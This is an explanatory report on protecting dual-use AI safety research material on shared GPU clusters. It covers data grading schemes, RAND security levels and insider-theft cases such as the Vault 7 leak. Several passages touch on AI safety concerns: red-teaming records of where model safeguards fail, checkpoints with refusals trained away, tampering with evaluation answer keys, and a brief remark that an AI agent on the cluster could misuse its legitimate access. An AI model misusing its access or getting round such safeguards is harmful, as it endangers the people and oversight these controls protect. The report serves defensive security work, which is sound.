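# Securing research compute that holds dual-use material

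## What sensitive material do AI safety researchers hold, and what is a shared GPU cluster?

AI safety researchers study how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their work is testing whether a model can help someone write malicious software or make a chemical weapon, and whether users can get around its refusals. These tests require and produce dual-use material, which is data, code or models that serve legitimate research but could also help someone cause serious harm. Researchers usually store this material where they run their experiments, on a shared cluster, which is a group of linked servers that many people use at once as a single system. Most of the servers have graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. Dual-use material should have few readers and few copies, which is hard to ensure on a system built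 to give many people fast access to a lot of data.

### The material

An exploit is a program or a sequence of inputs that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A harmless example is a small file that crashes an image viewer, with a note on the faulty line of code. Safety researchers hold exploits because they test whether models can find them. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the company had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of patches for 629. For each of the other 4,458, someone holds a written description of what is probably a usable flaw. Six outside security firms reproduce some of the findings before Anthropic reports them, so many of these descriptions exist in several places. Until the disclosure period ends, the public sees little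 more than a cryptographic hash of each finding, which anyone can use to check the details later.

Question sets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons measure how much a model knows that would help someone make one. Public sets avoid anything close to a recipe. The chemistry part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public benchmark, has 408 multiple-choice questions, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). They cover prerequisite, adjacent or component knowledge and omit whatever is too sensitive to publish, so a high score does not by itself show that a model could help anyone build a weapon, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out. Researchers who want a closer measurement have to write harder questions and keep them private. Such a question might ask which of four laboratory steps a novice would most likely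 get wrong, with an expert's explanation attached.

Some tests replace dangerous tasks with harmless ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tests in which a model helps synthesise a pharmaceutical or grow low-risk bacteria. Researchers often use these substitutes because studying real weapons work, or publishing the study, could breach national security law or the weapons conventions. This leaves a gap in the evidence, which adds to the uncertainty about how large the risk is.

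Red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points, produces a record of where a model's safeguards fail. The record might be a spreadsheet that lists reworded requests, the model's replies, and whether the model refused. The developer can use this record to fix the safeguards, but until they are fixed, anyone else who obtains it can use it to bypass them.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some experiments need a model that does not refuse, so that researchers can find out what it could do for someone who had defeated its refusals. Researchers either train the refusals away or obtain a version that never had them. They then hold a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The checkpoint looks like any other large file. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes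 and fits on a portable drive.

Developers also give outsiders access to models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a limited group of critical infrastructure operators would get access to its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, as SecureWorld reported in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* (2026). An outside tester may never see a model's weights and may hold only a key to an account on the developer's servers and a growing set of the model's answers. Those answers can themselves be dual-use material. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's own developers, and more than 99% of them were still unpatched when Anthropic described the work.

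Large developers can staff a security department, but small institutes hold the same kinds of material with far fewer people. FAR.AI, a Berkeley non-profit, has grown to just over 50 staff, according to its 2026 job advert *Research Engineer*. Another of its 2026 adverts, *Senior Research Engineer*, includes work on detecting and mitigating vulnerabilities in frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. FAR.AI handles non-public exploits and CBRN datasets, and it works with governments and frontier developers, whose security requirements can be strict. It runs its experiments on a cluster of rented "bare-metal" servers with H100 GPUs, Nvidia chips made for data centres. Bare metal means the institute rents whole machines without the layer of virtual machines that a cloud provider would otherwise manage, so it has to secure more of the software itself. Researchers use the same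 cluster for exploratory prototypes and for training large open-weight models across several servers.

### One job and the copies it leaves

*High-Performance Computing Security* (NIST, 2024) divides a cluster into four zones. Users log in through an access zone. Their programs run in a computing zone, made up of individual servers called nodes, and read data from a storage zone. Administrators operate the cluster from a management zone. The administrative software and accounts form the control plane, and whoever controls it can override the divisions between users.

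Suppose a researcher wants to put 400 private questions on chemical weapons to an open-weight model. She copies the file of questions from her laptop to her home directory on a cluster, keeping the original on the laptop. If she uses the cluster at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that lends GPU time to outside researchers, she connects to a login node that many people use at the same time, according to the Center's *Getting Started* page. On a typical shared file system, such as the one described in the University of Latvia's *User Data Area*, every compute node can access a file as soon as a user uploads it.

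Next she submits a job, which is a program with a request for a certain number of GPUs. A scheduler queues it and picks the node. The two common systems are Slurm, which was developed around batch jobs, and Kubernetes, which manages containers and suits long-running services. Some centres run both. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss national system of more than 2,500 nodes where Slurm handles the large training runs and Kubernetes manages about a dozen nodes.

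Most schedulers let every user see everyone else's queued and running jobs by default, according to *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* (Prout, Reuther and colleagues, 2024), which describes how MIT Lincoln Laboratory runs its supercomputers. The visible record can include the user's name, the job's name, the full command and the working directory. Although this record doesn't contain the question set itself, a job name such as "chem-private-eval" reveals that the set exists and who has it, and other users can read any password typed into the command.

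On the node, the program often runs inside a container, which packages it with the libraries it needs and keeps it apart from other programs, although they all share the node's operating-system kernel. If the researcher has put the questions in the container for convenience, every copy of the container includes them. Prout and colleagues found that users share, clone and modify containers, and that after a few years old ones are scattered through home directories and group folders and nobody remembers why they are there.

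The program then loads the model and the questions into the node's main memory and into GPU memory. A GPU has no built-in way to detect that the scheduler has reassigned it to another user, so data from the previous job stays in its memory unless administrators add a step that wipes it. NIST recommends resetting GPUs or rebooting nodes between jobs, but notes that expensive hardware sits idle while this happens.

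Temporary files are a more ordinary leftover. Programs write them to the node's own disk because it is faster than the network. At Charles University in Prague, users must clean up that disk by hand, though the cluster also offers a temporary folder in memory that jobs do not share, according to the university's *Storage* page. University of Warsaw's *Input data* page describes local disk partitions that are open to all users, and suggests copying input data there to reduce network traffic, which leaves another copy on each node a researcher uses.

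Shared storage holds the results and often much more. Center for AI Safety's *Storage* page describes a single file system for home directories, group folders, models and datasets, spread over the solid-state drives inside the compute nodes. Parts of the question file may therefore be on drives in machines that are running strangers' jobs. The main protection against those strangers is the permission settings that each node's operating system enforces. NIST warns that a rogue machine that attached itself to such a file system would have complete control of all its data. Some clusters add a burst buffer, a layer of fast storage that fetches data before a job begins and writes results out afterwards, so it also holds a copy for a while.

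If the model is too large for one node, several nodes work on it together over a fast network. Many clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one node read and write another's memory without going through the operating system's network stack. The Center for AI Safety's older guide gives delays in the single-digit microseconds. RDMA is fast because it bypasses the kernel, but NIST notes that it also bypasses the kernel's protections. The standard software for passing messages between nodes does not encrypt the data either, according to Prout and colleagues. The network stores nothing, but each participating node ends up with some of the data in its memory.

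Logs can also contain sensitive material. The researcher's program will probably save every question beside the model's answer, since she needs the transcript to check the scores, and this file is at least as sensitive as the question set. The management zone collects system logs from the entire cluster and may forward them to a monitoring service outside it. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* explains how to have the scheduler send a message by email or Slack, a commercial chat service, when a job begins or fails. A revealing job name could then end up on another company's servers.

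Deleting the questions from the home directory at the end of the project removes only one of several copies, and people often forget the backups. Leiden University's *Storage on ALICE* page mentions periodic backups of home directories, so a deleted file may survive for some time in a backup that the user cannot reach. Many other clusters make no backups by default, because the volumes are too large, and leave users to back up their own files. That may be worse for secrecy, since a careful researcher will then keep a second copy wherever she chooses, perhaps on the laptop where the file started.

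### Why research clusters are open by default

The published rules of the Center for AI Safety show that a cluster can be open without anyone neglecting security. Its older guide warns that users who make their home directory readable to others will lose their login, because others could then tamper with their access keys. The guide directs users to common directories for sharing models and datasets with everyone on the cluster. A team that wants its own folder fills in a short form, which the guide says lets staff identify the folder's owner and remove old files when a project ends.

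Adding people to a cluster is also easy. Under the Center for AI Safety's access policy, a lead researcher with an approved project may add up to four collaborators without further staff approval, and needs approval only to add more. Access normally lasts for one or two four-month periods. Projects are examined closely to determine whether they count as safety research, but the number of collaborators and the length of their access do not depend on what data the project holds.

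University clusters set file access by laboratory. According to Duke University's *Data* page, every member of a lab can read and write at the top level of the lab's shared space. UMBC's *Using your taki Account* describes a common workspace that is open to the research group by default. This suits a group that works on one problem, but it suits a safety institute less well if only four of its 44 people are allowed to see the CBRN questions.

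There are good reasons for this openness. A shared store of popular models spares every team from downloading the same hundreds of gigabytes. Schedulers place jobs from several users on one node by default because this leaves fewer processors idle. Research also moves fast. Conciatore and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers need to build and change their own software without waiting for staff, and that no central team could keep up with the requests. Almost every user writes code, as Prout and colleagues observe, but few trained as software developers, so a cluster constantly runs first drafts that nobody has checked for security. Protection can also slow systems down. The patches for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws, slowed them by 15 to 40%, and some operators preferred to run without the patches.

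The academic cluster NCShare forbids sensitive data on its storage, and the Swiss centre is building separate environments for such data that are air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. An institute that has one rented cluster and needs a sensitive dataset this month cannot do either without buying more machines, so it has to separate the data within the cluster it already has.

Those divisions protect confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read the material, and integrity, which means that nobody can alter it unnoticed. Integrity is easy to underrate in safety research. If someone changed thirty entries in the answer key of the chemistry test, the score would understate the model's knowledge, and a developer might release the model because of it. An altered file in a shared store of models would affect every project that loads it.

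An insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, handles it carelessly, acts under coercion, or has had their credentials stolen. This definition is deliberately broad and, like NIST's, includes accidents as well as malice, because side effects of normal work can expose data just as theft can. The researcher with the 400 questions becomes an insider in this sense if she accidentally leaves them on a node's local disk.

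## How is the sensitivity of a dataset graded?

An institute has to grade its data before it chooses controls, because no single rule suits everything on a cluster. If it protected every file as strictly as its most dangerous exploit, researchers would need approval to open a public benchmark, and exploratory work would stop. Rules suited to public benchmarks would let anyone with an account copy the CBRN questions. A grade is a label that specifies who may open a file, where they may store it and what they may take out.

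### Biosecurity Data Levels

In biology, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn by training on the data. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unrelated, so an experiment in a level 4 laboratory does not necessarily produce BDL-4 data.

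| Level | What a model could learn | Examples of data | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing listed below | All other biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Genetic sequences, protein structures | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Sequences annotated with their function, measurements of how viruses bind to tissue | Accredited identity |
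| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that are likely to infect humans transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and medicines | Laboratory tests of those traits, transmission rates in animals | Approval of the intended use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the known natural strains | Sequences of variants that experiments have shown to be enhanced | Pre-screening |

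Each level keeps the protections of the one below and adds more. At BDL-1, the provider logs who downloads what and why, and limits how much a user can download in a given time. BDL-2 adds hardware keys for logging in and watermarks, which are hidden identifiers that help trace a leaked copy. From BDL-3, the work must be done in a trusted research environment, a closed workspace where approved researchers analyse the data and take out only reviewed results. BDL-3 also adds decoy records that raise an alarm when someone opens them, and BDL-4 adds facial recognition.

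Some of these measures are not ready to use. Bloomfield and colleagues say that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. They also say that few academic researchers have the hardware for confidential computing, a part of BDL-3 that hides data from a machine's administrators. They expect small laboratories to struggle with the cost, and ask the US Congress to fund a shared platform.

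The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data, and the vast majority of that would stay open. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, estimated on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Bioinfohazards* that about 99% of data would fall in BDL-0. She called this "a pretty good guess" and said there were no numbers to base it on, because nobody tracks such datasets comprehensively. She thought the top two levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories, or fewer, though she knew less about what private companies produce.

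For a safety institute, the scheme's main limit is its narrow subject matter. All the examples in the restricted tiers concern viruses, and nearly all are laboratory measurements or sequences. On a literal reading, a private set of multiple-choice questions on virology would probably fall into BDL-0, no matter how much its explanations might help a novice. The scheme does not cover questions on chemical weapons.

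### Does withholding data work?

The levels make sense only if a model that lacks certain data also lacks the matching capability. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models whose developers deliberately left out viral data. ESM3, which generates proteins, did noticeably worse on virus benchmarks without viral proteins in its training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in human viruses. Its developers had excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes from its training data. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, described its performance on this task as effectively random. The ESM3 result is more informative because its developers trained versions with and without the filtering, while the Evo 2 team had no unfiltered version to compare.

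In a larger test from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2026, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Performance fell on viral proteins, most of all on those from viruses that infect humans, but largely held up on other proteins. The effect was greater in larger models. But fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on sequences from the missing viral families restored the lost performance, and cost only about $80 in H100 GPU time even for the largest models.

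The $80 computing cost is a problem for anyone who relies on filtering alone. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that some developers have used filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. The low cost strengthens the case for controlling the data itself, because if computing is that cheap, the data is the main thing an attacker still needs. Restricting the data could help as long as it is not already public.

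These experiments mostly removed sequences and structures, which belong in BDL-1. They do not test the assumption behind the higher levels, which is that measurements of what a virus does are especially useful for dangerous capabilities. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this and say the levels would need revision if models can generalise well enough from sequences. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone.

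The link between data and capability also looks weaker in general-purpose language models. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model, on less biology data than it used for o4-mini, so it expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology tests. However, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss did not fall behind the trend.

### The case against restricting data

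The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is sceptical of data restrictions. It is hard to tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction, so nobody can identify and remove in advance the data points that would teach a model to make a virus more virulent while keeping those that would help it confirm that a vaccine is harmless. The main option left is to exclude large swaths of data. The National Academies consider this impractical because the best models depend on using all available data, and they think it is more likely to hinder research than to help security.

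Supporters of the levels reply that they want to protect only a narrow band of data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that most biological data should stay open under their proposal, and that legitimate researchers could still use the rest. This answers much of the worry about hindering research, because an approved researcher could train a model on BDL-3 data. The exclusion that the National Academies criticise would keep that data out of every model.

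Restricting only a narrow band of data only partly solves the problem of definition, because someone must still decide which data fall within it. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US research rules as too vague because they require scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", but the definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all use the same phrase. They propose that a new Pathogen Data Board write more objective rules, naming the viral families, types of data and quantities that belong in each level. Lead researchers would grade their data before collecting it, and a committee would check the grade by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. Until such a board exists, two competent people could grade the same dataset differently.

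A pandemic would be the hardest test of the scheme. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, says that much of the early research on the virus might have been classed as BDL-3 or BDL-4, including measurements of how well it bound to human cells. Scientists shared the first genome on 10 January 2020, and vaccine makers were using such data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 nobody yet knew how significant this one was. The blog post is otherwise favorable to the levels, but it concludes that the exception has to take effect quickly, without waiting for a committee to deliberate.

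### Harvard's levels

Harvard University already uses a general grading scheme to decide where data may go. The Kempner Institute's *Security and Compliance* page, written for users of an AI cluster at Harvard, lists five levels:

- L1 is public data, such as published papers.
- L2 is low-risk confidential data, which includes most unpublished research.
- L3 is confidential and sensitive data, including many types of personal data.
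- L4 is high-risk data, such as medical records.
- L5 is for the most tightly controlled data.

The Kempner cluster accepts only L1 and L2 data. L3 data goes to FASSE, a separate secure environment, and regulated L4 data goes to another university service. Researchers who are unsure of their data's level must ask before uploading anything.

This is easy to follow because a user needs to know only the level of the data and the highest level the machine may hold. An institute with a single rented cluster can do the same if it builds a protected area for data above the cluster's limit or finds a partner that has one.

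Harvard's examples are mostly about privacy and regulation, which can mislead someone who holds dual-use material. The 400 private questions on chemical weapons contain no personal data, so a researcher who went by the examples alone could grade the questions L2, as ordinary unpublished research, and put them on the shared cluster. An institute that borrows a university's scheme should therefore add examples that cover exploits, weapons questions and models without safeguards.

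### Exploits, chemicals and nuclear data

Unlike most biological data, an exploit loses value fairly predictably. It is most sensitive while the software's developer doesn't know about the flaw, since nobody can defend against it. It stays sensitive after the finder reports the flaw, which is why the thousands of unpatched findings on Anthropic's dashboard matter. Releasing a patch can even raise the danger for a while, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find what changed. The danger falls only as people install the patch.

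An exploit's grade needs a review date, and the review should look at how many machines have the patch. Suppose a team finds a file that crashes an image viewer and gives it the top grade. The developer releases a patch on day 40. On day 70 the team finds that the viewer updates itself and nearly everyone has the new version, so the team can move the file to its ordinary research data. If the same faulty code also runs in hospital scanners that get one update a year, the file should keep its grade. The team should also keep the grade on any notes that describe a method for finding similar flaws in other programs.

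Without review dates, an archive of exploits fills up with old items that still carry the top grade. People then spend time guarding files that no longer matter, and they are likely to take the label less seriously on files that still need protection.

Two widely used security schemes partly cover this grading. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, but an unpatched flaw and a widely patched one can have the same base score. The Traffic Light Protocol labels information from red to clear to show how far a recipient may share it. It fits a written exploit report quite well but doesn't specify which machine may hold the report or when the label should change.

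The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them into three schedules. The schedules rank substances, so they are a poor guide to how sensitive a question is. The answer to a question about a banned nerve agent may be in any textbook, while the answer to one about a common chemical could reveal the step that novices usually get wrong.

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts nuclear data in its own legal category, called Restricted Data. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or on the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Whether data is included depends on its subject, regardless of who wrote it, so lawyers often call such information "born secret".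 It is unsettled how far the government can enforce this against private people. In 1979 it sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

The Restricted Data category is of little use to an institute sorting its own files, because the guides that explain which facts remain secret are often classified. Staff without a clearance therefore can't reliably tell whether a detailed question contains Restricted Data. They would need help from the US Department of Energy or a partner with cleared staff, and they should get it before they write the question so that they don't risk putting Restricted Data on a shared research cluster.

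### Do derived files inherit the grade?

Using a graded dataset may produce a trained model, logs, transcripts and embeddings (lists of numbers that a model uses to represent each item). If these files aren't graded too, anyone who can't open the dataset can look for the same information in them.

Bloomfield and colleagues would ban the export of raw weights from any model trained on high-hazard data, and they want safeguards against people extracting the training data from the model. Pannu explained in the interview that publishing a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data would largely defeat the controls on that data. *All of Us*, a health research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, has a similar rule. Researchers may build a model inside its online workspace but may not take it out, to avoid losing control of the data, according to the National Academies.

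The BDL proposal is less strict about embeddings, which Bloomfield and colleagues would rather store than raw sequences where possible. However, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested biological models whose developers had filtered out hazardous data and found that a linear probe, a very simple model trained on another model's internal numbers, could still pick up dual-use signals. Embeddings can evidently carry such signals, so an institute should test them before grading them lower than the source data.

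The same result shows a gap in inheritance, because a model trained only on open data would inherit an open grade even if it turned out to be dangerous. The alternative is to grade the model by what it can do. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a framework from NTI|bio, the biosecurity programme of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, that sets access to biological AI tools by each tool's own level of risk. This catches a dangerous model trained on open data, but someone has to test every tool, and a weak test could clear a model that deserves a high grade.

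A sensible rule is that a derived file starts with the grade of its source and keeps it until someone with the authority to lower it has reviewed the file. A model trained on the data is also tested, and it gets the higher of the source's grade and the grade from the test.

No BDL applies to the researcher's 400 chemistry questions, but she can use the BDL access conditions. She finds that 340 of the questions cover textbook chemistry, and the other 60 come with an expert's notes on where novices fail. She splits the file so that any identified member of the project can use the 340, while the 60 require approval for each use and stay in a closed workspace. If she had left them together, the whole set would have needed the stricter treatment.

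She then runs the 60 questions through a model. The transcript starts with the same grade as the questions, and it may need a higher one if the model gave a correct answer more detailed than the expert's notes. An error log that prints the question on which the program crashed also keeps the strict grade, and so does the container if she packed the questions inside it. A line that reads "41 of 60 correct" contains no chemistry, so a reviewer can probably release it to the rest of the institute. If she fine-tunes a model on the questions and notes, the new weights stay in the closed workspace even if the model later scores badly on a test, because the test may have missed what it learned.

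## Who might steal, leak or alter the material?

A grade shows how much harm a file could do. Before an institute chooses its defences, it also has to work out who might want the file and how they could reach it. Security engineers write this down as a threat model, which lists an asset, an adversary, an access route and a consequence.

In a threat model for the researcher's 60 hardest chemistry questions, the asset is the expert's notes on where novices fail. The adversary might be a user from another project with a login on the same cluster, and the route might be a copy that the researcher's program left on a node's local disk. The consequence is that the adversary learns how to avoid a mistake that would have stopped him. Wiping the disk after each job closes that route, but an administrator can still read the questions in the researcher's home directory. A threat model for tampering,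 such as a change to the answer key, has the same parts.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Many discussions of AI security use a scale from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how developers could stop thieves from copying the weights of frontier models. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and defined five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5. A capacity combines the money, skill, people and infrastructure behind an attack with any access the attackers already have. Each one includes everything the capacities below it can do. Five security levels match them, so a system at SL3 should withstand an OC3 operation:

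- SL1 withstands amateurs (OC1).
- SL2 withstands professionals who look for easy targets (OC2).
- SL3 withstands criminal groups and insiders (OC3).
- SL4 withstands the standard operations of leading state agencies and similar institutions (OC4).
- SL5 withstands the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

Developers do not publish their security levels. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, and that some were much further behind. This informal estimate from May 2025 covered companies with far more security staff than a small institute has.

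To decide which defences belong in which level, RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights and asked the experts to rate how feasible each was for each capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1. If an attack scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and 3 for OC4, for example, the defence against it would first appear in SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably infeasible below OC4 but feasible for OC4 or OC5.

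The scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion and assume the victim is an average technology company with only basic protections. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital attacks, and generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. They disagreed a lot about break-ins, supply chains and spies, and about what the most capable attackers can do.

RAND's scale fits insiders poorly. It puts them in OC3 with criminal groups, a category RAND acknowledges is very diverse. A systems administrator with no budget may already have access that a gang would spend months trying to get. An institute that worries mainly about its own staff will therefore learn more from RAND's list of attacks than from its levels.

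### From model weights to small files

RAND chose to study weights partly because they are easier to guard than other secrets. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them should show up as an unusually large transfer. Most people who work with the weights never need to read them in full, so a developer can put them behind an interface that answers queries without releasing the file. RAND contrasts this with a model's architecture, which many engineers need to know and any of them could leak from memory. Thiergart makes the same point about algorithmic secrets, which may be only a couple of lines of code.

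The 400 chemistry questions are much more like a model's architecture than its weights, because they would fit in an email attachment and a researcher has to read them to do her job. A short exploit is just as easy to move. A checkpoint without safeguards falls in between, since it takes a while to upload but is easy to carry out on a drive.

RAND's 38 attacks fall into nine categories, and most of them apply to datasets with some changes.

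| RAND's category | Example | For a dataset on a shared cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Attacking software that lacks a patch | Applies unchanged |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking a user out of a password | One researcher's login may be enough |
| Undermining access control | Exploiting a flaw in the login software | Applies unchanged |
| Bypassing security altogether | Finding a less protected copy | Matters more, because jobs leave copies in containers, logs and backups |
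| AI-specific attacks | Training an imitation on a model's answers | Matters mainly for models, though one trained on the data may reveal some of it |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping on a connection | A small file takes less time to capture |
| Physical access | Breaking in, or planting a device | Applies to laptops as well as servers |
| Supply chain | Going through a vendor that has access | Includes the server provider and any outside experts who write questions |
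| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, or getting a spy hired | Matters more, because people can memorise or photograph questions |

The list omits attacks that alter data, such as poisoning a training set, because they are less likely to help anyone steal weights. A security level is therefore a poor guide to whether someone could change an answer key. Thiergart argues that the incentive to sabotage a rival's models will grow as the gap between AI developers in different countries closes, and that slow, covert sabotage would be very hard to detect. Her argument concerns large developers. Anyone who wants a particular model to pass a safety institute's tests would also have a motive to sabotage the institute.

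### Five kinds of insider

Insiders already have access, so an institute can't rely on keeping them out. They differ in why they cause harm and in what might stop them.

A malicious employee acts on their own behalf, often for money or out of a grievance. They use their own login and might open only files their job allows them to open. The theft can look like ordinary work until they take the files out.

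An outsider may coerce or recruit an employee to steal, leak or alter the material. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job as methods. A background check at hiring will not catch pressure that begins three years later. The outsider can also provide money and technical help that the employee would lack alone.

Careless employees mean no harm. They include the researcher who leaves her questions on a node's disk and the colleague who lends someone a badge as a favour. Threats of punishment do little in such cases, since nobody intended to break a rule. Making safe working practices the easiest ones to follow helps more.

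An employee whose credentials are stolen may not know it. An attacker can trick the employee into revealing a password, guess it, or find an access key in a file that someone left readable. The attacker's actions then appear in the logs under the employee's name, so an investigation may start with the wrong person.

Administrators and contractors may have more access than any researcher. A cluster administrator can usually read every project's files and may be able to delete the logs that record this. Contractors can have similar access but be managed by a different company. Charles Littlejohn took a job as a consultant to the US tax authority in 2017 to steal President Trump's tax returns, according to the court opinion quoted in Free Beacon's *Appeals Court Affirms 5-Year Prison Term for Source who Leaked Tax Info*. He also took tax data on about 7,600 of the wealthiest Americans and leaked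 it to journalists. In July, Bantz (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Backs Maximum Prison Term For Trump Tax Leaker* that the appeals court had upheld his sentence.

One person can fit several of these descriptions, and an AI agent running on the cluster can also misuse legitimate access. Three well-documented thefts show how the types combine.

### The CIA's hacking tools

In March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a large collection of CIA hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. An internal review, the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), concluded that an employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes in spring 2016. The CIA could not be more precise because it did not monitor what users did on DevLAN, the network that held the tools.

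The CIA's programmers developed the tools on DevLAN, a network that had much in common with a research cluster. Users shared administrator passwords, could open old data indefinitely, and faced no effective controls on copying files to removable drives. Most of the sensitive tools were open to people who did not need them. The review blamed a culture that too often put creativity and collaboration ahead of security. Yet DevLAN was formally accredited and met all the agency's requirements at the time, so passing an audit should not much reassure an institute unless the audit covers these points.

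The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. According to the review, the agency might still not have known if the thief had given the files to a foreign state and nobody had published them.

The "Gold" folder on DevLAN, which held the final versions of the tools and was better protected than the rest, was probably not stolen. The CIA judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it, partly because WikiLeaks was publishing older versions of tools when Gold held newer ones that were easier to use. The folder was also several terabytes, which made it harder to export. This is the closest the case comes to comparing better and less protected files, but it can't separate the effect of the protection from that of the size. A set of exploits or questions would be much smaller, so it would have to rely on the protection alone.

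The employee was Joshua Schulte, a programmer who had helped write the tools. He abused administrator privileges to take them, according to Nextgov's *Ex-CIA officer and WikiLeaks source sentenced to 40 years for largest breach* (2024). Prosecutors said he wanted revenge for how the CIA had responded to his earlier security breaches, according to *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks sentenced to 40 years* (2024), from MCAC, a Maryland state agency. The CIA's review also found that the agency had failed to act on warning signs about someone with access, and that its medical, personnel and security offices had not always combined what each knew.

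At his trial in 2022, Schulte told the jury that hundreds of people had access and could have stolen the files, according to TRT World's *Ex-staffer convicted in 'biggest theft' of secret info in CIA history*. Shared passwords and missing logs make such a defence possible, but the jury convicted him on nine counts. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, most of it for the leak and the rest for possessing child sexual abuse material, as Fortune (2024) reported.

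### Exploits for sale at Trenchant

Trenchant, a unit of the US defence contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and develops exploits for them. Peter Williams stole from it for three years and was its general manager by the time of his arrest. Lawfare reports that he had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency.

Starting in 2022, Williams took eight exploit components that Trenchant meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government among its customers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He signed contracts for a payment per sale and further payments for later support, which gave him a continuing reason to stay in his job. He sent the files through encrypted channels.

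Prosecutors valued the deals at up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and Lawfare puts the amount Williams received at about $1.3 million, or roughly $160,000 per component. That gives a rough idea of what a thief might earn from an institute's undisclosed exploits, although Trenchant's were probably more polished than a typical research finding. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million.

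According to the Justice Department, he kept stealing for three years at a company whose business was secret exploits. Its account does not explain how investigators caught him. His seniority also matters for a small institute, where one director may approve every request for access, because those approvals would not stop the director from stealing.

Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, a house and luxury goods. The court scheduled a hearing in May on compensation. The US Treasury also imposed sanctions on the broker, as CyberScoop reported.

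### A year of uploads at Google

Google's defences were much stronger than the CIA's had been. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment in *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Google logged file transfers, required two-factor login and restricted sensitive documents to staff whose work related to them. Its systems also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in.

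Linwei Ding was a software engineer for Google's AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. In May 2022 he began copying text from those documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading them to a personal Google Cloud account. This helped him avoid immediate detection, presumably because the uploads no longer looked like copies of the originals. He continued for almost a year. The number of files was more than 500 in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in the US Department of Justice's 2025 charges.

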